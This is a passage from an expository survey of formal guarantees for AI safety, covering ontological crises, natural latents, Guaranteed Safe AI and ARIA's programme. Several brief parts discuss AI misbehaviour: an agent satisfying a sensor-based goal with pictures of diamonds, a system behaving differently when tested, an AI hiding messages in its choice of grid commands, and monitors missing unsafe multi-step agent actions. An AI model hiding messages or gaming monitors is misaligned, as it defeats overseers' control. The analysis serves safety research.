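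The guarantee also applies only to images generated by a network. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their image model on simulated scenes, and no theorem bounds how far its images can differ from those of a real camera. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies handle camera images directly, and that researchers use substitutes such as simplified perception networks and special models of image formation.

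Another method is to measure the perception system's errors and replace its estimate with a set of states likely to contain the true one. The controller must then act safely for every state in the set. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) points out that earlier work with simplified perception models lacked a guarantee connecting real perception errors to safety. Statistical bounds can help, but their failure probabilities add up over time. At 20 images a second, a ten-second approach involves 200 images. If each set contains the true state with probability 99.9 per cent, and nothing more is known about how the errors are related, the guaranteed probability that all 200 sets contain it is only 80 per cent.

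## A goal carried into a new world model

The collision-avoidance proofs describe the world in fixed terms, such as the distance and bearing of another aircraft. An AI system that keeps learning might replace its terms with new ones. If its goal, or a guarantee about its behaviour, refers to things that the new model doesn't contain, someone has to translate it into the new terms. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, often discuss this problem using the example of an agent that is supposed to make diamonds.

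### Diamonds after nuclear physics

*Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. In its example, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent has a *world model*, a description of its surroundings that it uses to predict the results of its actions. This model treats each atom as a basic object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bound to it. The agent's *utility function*, which scores outcomes, counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others of type 6.

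Suppose the agent then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and adopts a model that contains only these. Nothing in the new model has type 6, so every outcome scores zero. A guarantee in the old terms, such as "the amount of diamond never falls", becomes trivially true and no longer protects any real diamond.

The programmers could instead allow only models built from basic atoms, but then the agent would need some other explanation for experiments in nuclear physics. According to the article, the simplest explanation would be an enormous computer, made of basic atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's sensors. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the simulation.

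De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the need for such a translation an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is a model's list of what exists. Defining the goal by sensor readings avoids the crisis, because the sensors stay the same when the model changes. But an agent whose goal is to see diamonds can then achieve it by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

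Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats ontological crises as part of a larger problem. An agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it can't model everything in fine detail. It needs a *multi-level world model*, which might use wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. The levels don't match perfectly and may contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, since coarse models are only approximate, or it may mean that a level needs revising. Standard probability theory gives little help in telling these cases apart.

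Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people keep their values when their understanding of physics changes because the things they value exist only in high-level models. For example, people still wanted chairs after learning about quarks. Demski and Garrabrant would also like to know what happens to values when the high-level model changes radically.

### A probabilistic map between models

De Blanc proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite list of hidden states. An action moves the model from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and each state gives a probability for every sensor reading. The method has four steps:

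1. Choose a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that does the reverse.
2. For each action, translate every new state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly. Then do the same starting from the old states.
3. Compare the sensor readings that the two models predict for matching states.
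4. Pick the φ and ψ that make the sum of all these differences, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as small as possible.

If T₀ and T₁ are the effects of one action in the old and new models, the second step asks for

T₁ ≈ ψ∘T₀∘φ and T₀ ≈ φ∘T₁∘ψ.

This is a looser version of the commuting condition, applied in both directions. The value of a new state is the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it. Only the states' behavior matters, not their names.

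De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A computer search from ten random starting points found several maps that no small change would improve. The best map matched the right-hand ends of the two corridors, so the agent's goal survived as most people would expect. This map translated the new middle cell as the old second or third cell, with a probability of about half each. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, standing in the new middle cell would have been worth about half as much as reaching the goal, without anyone having chosen that value.

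De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) calls it a preliminary attempt.

### Does carbon-14 count?

After discovering neutrons, the diamond-making agent has to decide whether carbon-14 is carbon. Like ordinary carbon-12, it has six protons and forms four bonds. But its two extra neutrons make it about as heavy as nitrogen-14, the most common form of nitrogen.

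Suppose the old model of an atom has two states, carbon and nitrogen, and the new one has three, carbon-12, carbon-14 and nitrogen-14. The only action is to wait, which changes nothing if we ignore carbon-14's decay into nitrogen over thousands of years. De Blanc's method has to merge two of the new states. If it merges carbon-12 and carbon-14, the best ψ can do is turn "carbon" back into each of them half the time. The round trip then returns each of these two states correctly with probability ½, so each adds log₂ 2 = 1 bit to the score, for a total of 2 bits. Merging any other pair adds the same amount, and no map adds less, so the choice of pair has to come from the sensor readings.

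| What the sensor shows | Best translation of carbon-14 |
|---|---|
| bonds only | carbon |
| weight only | nitrogen |
| both, with equal small chances of error | carbon and nitrogen tie |
| neither | six maps tie |

When the sensor shows both weight and bonds, carbon-14 fits the old model equally well as carbon with a misread weight or as nitrogen with misread bonds. If the old model allowed no sensor errors, such an atom would be impossible in it, and every map would have an infinite score. When the sensor shows neither, six maps tie, and one of them translates both kinds of carbon as nitrogen, and nitrogen as carbon.

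Soundness doesn't determine which translation to use either. Waiting changes nothing in either model, so translating carbon-14 as carbon and translating it as nitrogen both satisfy the commuting condition exactly. But a rule against destroying carbon protects carbon-14 only if it is translated as carbon.

*Ontology identification* treats this as a question about values. It compares carbon-14 to a chimpanzee, which has some of a person's mental abilities but not others. A definition of "person" based on those abilities therefore also determines how much chimpanzees matter. The paper recommends that the agent ask its programmers when the possible translations lead to different plans. However, the agent must then find its programmers in the new model, which raises the same problem. Engineers could require the agent to obey a prohibition under every candidate translation. That would protect both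 kinds of carbon, as long as the candidates include the right translation.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which a translation is guaranteed to exist. Alice and Bob, who may be people or AI systems, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the observations with *latent variables*, quantities that a model infers instead of observing. Alice's latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

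- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas. Either state determines the temperature almost exactly. Given the temperature, the positions and velocities of the molecules in one region tell you practically nothing about those in the other.

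Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of any latent variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value b of Bob's variable. But Alice can calculate Λ from either of them, and the two answers always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if they don't vary, so b leaves just one possible value for Λ.

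No weaker condition on Alice's variable would be enough, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. Each satisfies mediation trivially, so Λ has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

### How much approximation the theorem allows

If the conditions hold only approximately, Bob's variable determines Alice's up to a remaining uncertainty of at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error,

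all measured in bits. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin with an unknown bias, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Alice's variable is whether most of the flips in the first batch came up heads, and Bob's is the bias. The second batch usually reveals the majority in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero, and the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

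That figure is an average over coins. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, and for a fair coin, knowing the bias barely helps to guess the majority. As with the cholesterol diets, a small average error doesn't support a guarantee about each case.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. An earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), gives an example in which their predictions differ. A channel carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that it copies the message perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that its output is random. Each gives the other's view a chance of about one in 10¹⁵, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind, but Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty.

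Readers replied that Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, and that a short piece of evidence can rightly change someone's concepts. This reply is reasonable, but it limits how useful the theorem is in an ontological crisis, when new evidence has just changed the agent's predictions.

Another result concerns *stochastic* natural latents, which satisfy weaker conditions and may contain irrelevant random noise. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever one exists, a noise-free natural latent with a comparable error also exists, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw. In August 2026 Lorell used AI systems to produce a new proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean. *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* reports that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Contributors soon lowered the bound to 96 and showed that the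 true factor is at least 1.948. With a factor of 96, an error of 0.01 bits could become 0.96 bits. A yes-or-no concept contains at most 1 bit, so the bound is still too loose to be very useful for such concepts.

### Whether "diamond" and "harm" qualify

The theorem applies only to concepts that meet the conditions, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents do not always exist. Suppose two doctors judge whether a treatment harmed each patient. Each says "yes" half the time, and they agree on nine patients in ten. If "harm" means the first doctor's verdict, the second doctor's verdict leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, so redundancy fails. A model with no concept of harm leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained, so mediation fails. With hundreds of doctors, the majority verdict might come close to being a natural latent, but it would include any mistake they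 had all learned in training.

"Diamond" does better because any small piece of a large, uniform crystal shows whether the crystal is diamond, so redundancy holds. A model that fully explains what the pieces have in common must therefore determine whether they are diamond. If carbon-14 is evenly mixed through the crystal, the model must also determine its proportion. The theorem doesn't settle whether a crystal made of carbon-14 should count toward the goal. It also doesn't show how to find the concept inside an AI system, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that matching words to latent variables remains hard.

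A goal usually concerns one of many features that observations share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* accounts for this by assigning separate latent variables to the information shared by different groups of observations. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. In the exact version, one agent's variable is a function of the other agent's matching variable and the broader variables above it.

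Wentworth and Lorell expect many useful concepts to be natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that satisfies mediation, so a system that can pass on only limited information has reason to use it. It also contains the most information that satisfies redundancy, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies already have most of the concepts. They also note that researchers find apparently human concepts in neural networks. Wentworth argues in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) that this matters for goals because human values depend on latent variables in people's world models, not on the low-level state of the universe.

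This evidence is suggestive, but babies and their parents have similar brains, and many neural networks learn from human text. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the idea that very different minds will settle on the same abstractions. In a comment on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a reader worried that it is circular to start from a human concept such as "dog" and work backwards. According to the post, nearly all its examples have subtleties that could stop the proposed variable from being a natural latent.

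Ziyin and Chuang prove that certain simple linear networks learn the same internal representation, up to a rotation, even when their sizes and training data differ. But most solutions that fit the data equally well don't share a representation, so the agreement comes from the training method and not just from accurate prediction. Ziyin and Chuang also identify at least six ways this agreement can fail.

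### Shared information and prediction over time

A natural latent captures what two sets of observations share, while a coarse description has closure if its present state predicts its future. A variable can have either property without the other.

If two people photograph the gauge on the tank with the 35 cm pump, and the photographs have nothing else in common, the reading is a natural latent between the photographs. But it lacks closure, because a middle reading can be followed by either high or overflow. Now suppose marbles move at random between two connected boxes, and none enter or leave. The total number of marbles never changes, so it has closure. But the total can't be determined from either box alone, so it is not a natural latent between the boxes.

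The two properties can coincide when X₁ is the state of a system now and X₂ is its state much later. If part of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed, Wentworth and Lorell expect the unchanging part to be an approximate natural latent. Its present value also predicts its later value.

An agent that has to keep diamonds safe for years needs both a translation of "diamond" and a model that predicts what will happen to the diamonds. The agent also changes the world it observes. Alice and Bob may agree about every crystal found in nature but disagree about materials that only the agent would make. The theorem covers those materials only if Alice's and Bob's predictions about them also agree.

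## Guaranteed Safe AI and proofs about a modelled world

An AI system with the right goal may still do damage if nobody can predict what its actions will lead to. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should act only with a mathematical guarantee about those consequences. The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

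A robustness proof for a neural network relates its input to its output. Whether an output hurts somebody depends on what happens afterwards, and a specification can't include that without a model of the network's surroundings. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate those effects where feasible.

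Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The guarantee would not require anyone to understand the system's inner workings, as long as the verifier could check the system or its outputs.

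### Levels of rigour

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each of the three parts has its own scale, so level 4 on one does not correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | human judges' intuitions | improvised tests |
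| 2 | AI that generates causal models, checked against human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for a few limited properties | randomised tests |
| 4 | sound abstractions of physical law | formal logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | automated search for inputs that cause failures |
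| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | parts written by AI and audited by people | the same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written, for comprehensive properties | sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | level 7, with a figure for how much is still uncovered |
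| 9 | | | a sound limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can combine world models of different levels, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

At level 4 of the world-model scale, proofs about the model would also hold for the underlying physics. The paper defines a sound abstraction using the condition that the repaired tank model met, extended to systems that behave randomly.

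### A limit on added harm

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, set up a programme to develop the idea. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, gives an example of a specification. It limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If the limit is one in 10,000, the specification is

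P(injury if the AI acts, and no injury if it does nothing) ≤ 0.0001.

Both halves refer to the same circumstances, such as the same weather and equipment faults. Only one of them can happen, so no experiment can observe both. Suppose that injuries occur on 300 days in a million without the AI and on 200 days in a million with it. If those 200 days are all among the 300, the AI adds no harm. If none of them are, the AI prevents injuries on 300 days and causes them on 200 others, so it adds harm on two days in 10,000, which is twice the limit. A randomised trial would find the same two totals in either case, so the world model has to be used to determine which case is real.

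Dalrymple suggests balancing an electricity grid as one application. A proof that an AI grid controller meets this specification would need every link in the table.

| Link | What has to be true | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The formal term "injury" covers the injuries people want to prevent. | human judgement |
| Comparison | The model is right about what happens if the AI does nothing. | causal theory, partly testable |
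| Routes to harm | The model includes every way a command can lead to an injury, including what people do in a blackout. | engineering knowledge, accident records |
| Starting state | The grid is in a state that the proof covers. | sensors |
| Controller | The limit holds for the program as the chip runs it. | proof, plus tests of the chip |
| Commands | Generators and switches respond as modelled, and the AI has no other way to act. | tests, inspection |
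| Deduction | The proof is valid. | proof checker |
| Identity | The proof is about the installed system. | digital signatures, inspection |
| Duration | All of this stays true until the guarantee expires. | monitoring |

Mathematical proof can establish the deduction and much of the controller link. If each of the other seven links had a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as seven in 10,000. The grid could then exceed the limit even if the proven risk was zero.

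### Dickson's critique and the reply

Andrew Dickson, who wrote the best-known critique of Guaranteed Safe AI, doubts that anyone will prove strong claims about AI in the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the main objections and answers them.

Dickson argues that proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Proving anything about the world itself would also require detailed data about its initial conditions, which are often hard to measure. Success in verifying software is weak evidence that such proofs are possible. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing, and a short circuit could still have stopped the computer.

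Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI accept that every guarantee is about a model, but reply that the model must be correct, not exact. It can state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature, and it can leave other quantities unspecified. A proof then has to hold for every value those quantities might take, so nobody needs to measure them precisely. The guarantee can limit the probability of failure rather than rule it out. It can also cover a short period and need renewal. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model, as monitors of an aircraft's motion do, and hand control to a simpler backup if they disagree.

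The reply's logic is correct, as the proof about the tank showed, but someone has to know that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The reply's example of a good abstraction doesn't show how to know this kind of thing. In that example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but, as the reply acknowledges, nobody has certified a limit on the simulation's error.

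### A generator, a battery and a safe range

Suppose an island uses 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity. An AI system sets the output of the generators, and a battery covers any difference of up to 10 MW between output and demand. A larger difference causes a blackout. The world model allows demand to change in any way, but by no more than 2 MW a minute.

After t minutes, demand is somewhere between 100 − 2t and 100 + 2t. A constant output g is safe for that long if both ends of the range are within 10 MW of it:

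90 + 2t ≤ g ≤ 110 − 2t.

| Minutes until the next command | Possible demand (MW) | Safe outputs (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 to 102 | 92 to 108 |
| 3 | 94 to 106 | 96 to 104 |
| 5 | 90 to 110 | 100 only |
| 10 | 80 to 120 | none |

The battery can handle a 20 MW range of demand. If the range of possible demand is wider than that, the verifier has to reject every output, even if demand rarely moves that far. It has to reject leaving the generators alone too, because that is also a choice of output.

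A more cautious model reaches this point sooner. If demand can change by 5 MW a minute, the longest safe period falls from five minutes to two. If a factory that uses 25 MW can switch off at any moment, no output is safe for any period. The engineers would need a bigger battery, or a rule that the factory must shut down gradually. Such a rule would change the island to fit the model, as the smaller pump changed the tank to fit its model.

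Short periods and a backup do help. In the arrangement the reply describes, the main controller only has to keep the system in a state from which the backup can recover. Suppose checks happen every minute and a reserve plant needs two minutes to take over. The difference between output and demand can grow by 2 MW before the next check and by 4 MW during the changeover. The verifier can therefore accept any command that leaves the difference at 4 MW or less, and nobody has to forecast demand more than three minutes ahead. The factory would still cause a blackout before the reserve plant could take over.

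The choice among safe commands can also carry information. If the AI chooses an output between 96 and 104 MW in steps of 0.1 MW, it has 81 options, and sending a command every three minutes could carry about 380 bytes of hidden messages a day. The reply suggests accepting a solution only if it comes with a proof that no other solution meets the requirements. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. On the island, engineers could do this by requiring the safe output closest to 100 MW.

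### How anyone would know that the range is right

The proof for the island depends on the figure of 2 MW a minute. Equipment that physically prevented faster changes would support that figure well. Without such equipment, the engineers would have to rely on records of past demand.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

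(1 − ε)ⁿ.

To keep the total doubt below one in 10,000, ε can be at most about 0.0001/n, where n is the length of the guarantee. Establishing that bound with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/ε observations without a single case, or 30,000 times the length of the guarantee. The same rule applies to rare errors in explanations of neural networks.

| Length of guarantee | Highest ε per minute | Records needed without a violation |
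|---|---|---|
| one hour | 1.7 in a million | 3.4 years |
| one day | 7 in 100 million | 82 years |
| one year | 1.9 in 10 billion | 30,000 years |

A guarantee for one hour looks achievable, but it is much weaker. If the engineers renew it every hour, and the model has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong each time, the formula guarantees only a 42 per cent chance that the model holds for a whole year. The engineers could widen the range to make violations rarer, but then fewer commands would be safe.

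These figures also assume that each minute is independent and that the future resembles the past. An AI that sets electricity prices could break the second assumption. If it cut the price, 5,000 car chargers of 7 kW each could add 35 MW within a minute, which no earlier record would show. A system that searches for high-scoring plans is more likely than an ordinary operator to find such gaps, as the search that produced Thompson's evolved circuit did. The records therefore support the range best when the AI acts much as previous operators did, but that is also when it improves on them least.

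### People and viruses

Ranges must be much wider when the model includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If the set for a chatbot's user contains everything a person could do, it includes violence after any message, so no message can be proved safe. If the set excludes violence, someone has to justify the exclusion. The reply concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individuals do. It recommends areas with well-understood science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains.

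The dispute over dangerous DNA is harder to judge. Dickson holds that predicting what a new virus will do requires simulating the whole human body. The reply proposes a narrower test, which would model each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus into the cell, the virus can't infect people. The reply acknowledges that the test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that the full system it imagines, with a stock of antibodies against each threat, is too difficult for now.

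The narrower test avoids simulating a body, and rejecting some harmless sequences is acceptable if that makes the test sound. But it is sound only if a virus can't enter a cell by a route the test ignores. Herpes viruses need several of their proteins to work together to enter a cell, and a test that checks one pair at a time could miss that. Passing the test also wouldn't show that a virus is harmless, because one that destroys crops but doesn't infect people would pass.

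Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to doubts about world models. They argue that the AI systems that worry people most are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems can exist, so can accurate models of the world. This is a good argument that accurate prediction is possible, but a verifier has to bound the results of every plan it might approve, whereas an AI trying to cause harm has to predict the results of only one.

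### Starting from physical law

Physical law might provide firmer limits than past records. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) is to build it so that it provably meets human requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Tegmark and Omohundro's plan as starting with simple devices, such as sensors and memory chips, that come with proofs based on physics. Larger systems then combine these devices, and the proofs for the larger systems combine the devices' proofs. One such device would erase its secret keys if anybody tampered with it. The plan includes hardware because attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of chips, as with Rowhammer.

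The case for physics as a foundation is that the known laws seem complete for everyday conditions. Chemical bonds involve energies below 10 electronvolts, and accelerators have tested the laws up to about ten billion times that energy. Physicists still lack a theory of quantum gravity, but Dalrymple and colleagues see no sign that the effects of quantum gravity matter for present AI systems. A specification can also forbid a system from creating conditions in which the laws are untested.

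A proof from physical law doesn't have to simulate every particle. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. If nothing pushes it, its energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never increases, where v is its speed and x its distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so x is never more than √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and an energy of 2 joules, the weight never moves more than 20 cm from rest. Friction only removes energy, so the limit still holds. Nobody needs to know where the weight started, only how much energy it had.

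A quantity that proves a property in this way, and is easier to check than to find, is called a *certificate*. Researchers can train neural networks to act as certificates for some control systems, but nobody has found a certificate for injuries on a power grid. The limit on the spring no longer holds once somebody pushes the weight.

Critics mostly doubt that knowing the laws is enough. A computer with unlimited power could perhaps calculate the freezing point of water from the laws of particle physics, but chemists have to approximate, and they choose their approximations partly by observing real water. A proof of soundness would need a certified error bound for every approximation. The derivation of the fluid equations from colliding spheres shows how hard even one such step can be. Effective theories avoid such derivations, but a proof that uses them depends on their measured constants.

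The laws also leave out facts about how things happen to be. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics can't show whether a molecule is poisonous to people, because that depends on what human cells contain, which researchers have to infer from data.

An attacker can make a model false by tampering with something below its level of detail. For example, the equations for a steel beam assume steel without defects, and someone who interferes with its manufacture can break that assumption. Omohundro accepts this kind of point, writing about self-driving cars that safety analyses must "integrate analyses on multiple levels". That requires more proofs of soundness between levels. Engineers may be able to supply them for a sealed device with a few parts, but nobody has suggested how to construct them for a city full of people.

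### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's first thesis described a planned *gatekeeper*, an AI that would let another AI act only within agreed limits. Dalrymple hoped that demonstrating it in at least one practical field would persuade AI developers to agree to use the most powerful systems only behind such safeguards. In Dalrymple's analysis, agreement would be rational if the safe route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI.

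In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing the plan. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled the part of the programme meant to adapt AI models for this work and moved its £18 million into tools that let AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann points to the seL4 kernel, which withstood testers' sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people aboard.

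Researchers are still working on how to combine models at different scales. Ammann describes a search for a common language that can express differential equations, random processes, electronic circuits and neural networks, so that a model of a chip can become part of a model of the machine it controls. In an example from Dalrymple's thesis, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand for electricity in a model of the grid. A common language would let researchers state and check the link between two models, but they would still need measurements to find out whether either model fits the world.

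*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project from the new phase that aims to build verified software for running large language models. Requests from many customers often share one processor, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another or cut off everyone's service. Verifying this software is a much smaller and more realistic aim than proving that a model's answers do no harm.

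Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought that most of the difficulty lay in writing models and specifications. The change of course fits what has happened since. AI can now produce proofs on a large scale, as Anthropic showed with software libraries, but it is less reliable at turning ordinary language into formal specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that the translations usually follow the rules of the formal language but often get the meaning wrong. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme funds tools that help people examine both.

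### What people can prove now

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes much the same distinction as Smith did in 1985, between what a software proof covers and the world. The table pairs each claim about a system or a model of it, on the left, with a similar-sounding claim about the world.

| Claim about a system | Claim about the world |
|---|---|
| A software library doesn't crash on any input below a certain size. | Nobody can break into a computer that uses it. |
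| A server never gives one customer's data to another. | No customer's secrets get out. |
| A controller keeps two modelled aircraft apart. | The aircraft never collide. |
| A DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list. | Nobody uses it to make a dangerous virus. |
| An AI agent never makes a payment without approval. | The agent never helps anyone commit fraud. |

Researchers have proved claims like the first, and Keystone is working towards the second. Researchers have also proved claims like the third for small networks under strict assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues' easier early targets include synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Software that checks each payment can enforce the last claim, if the agent has no other way to pay.

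Moving from left to right requires extra premises. For the synthesiser, these include that the list contains every dangerous sequence and that nobody can join harmless pieces into a dangerous one afterwards. For the server, they include that the chip's timing doesn't leak information. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats such premises as the conditions under which a proof means anything, and asks that people be able to inspect them, especially when an AI has written the proof.

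The claims on the left are still useful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance, on the grounds that it can secure many vulnerable components even though it can't remove all risk. An AI agent that tries to escape its limits would have to get past those components first.

For agents that carry out long tasks, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that monitoring during operation is the most mature method and the only one with demonstrated commercial use. However, its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. For example, an agent changing a customer's flight might cancel the old booking, which the rules allow, before the monitor blocks the payment for a new one. The customer would then have no flight, even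 though the monitor let through only permitted actions. Preventing this would require a specification that covers the whole exchange and a world model that includes the airline.
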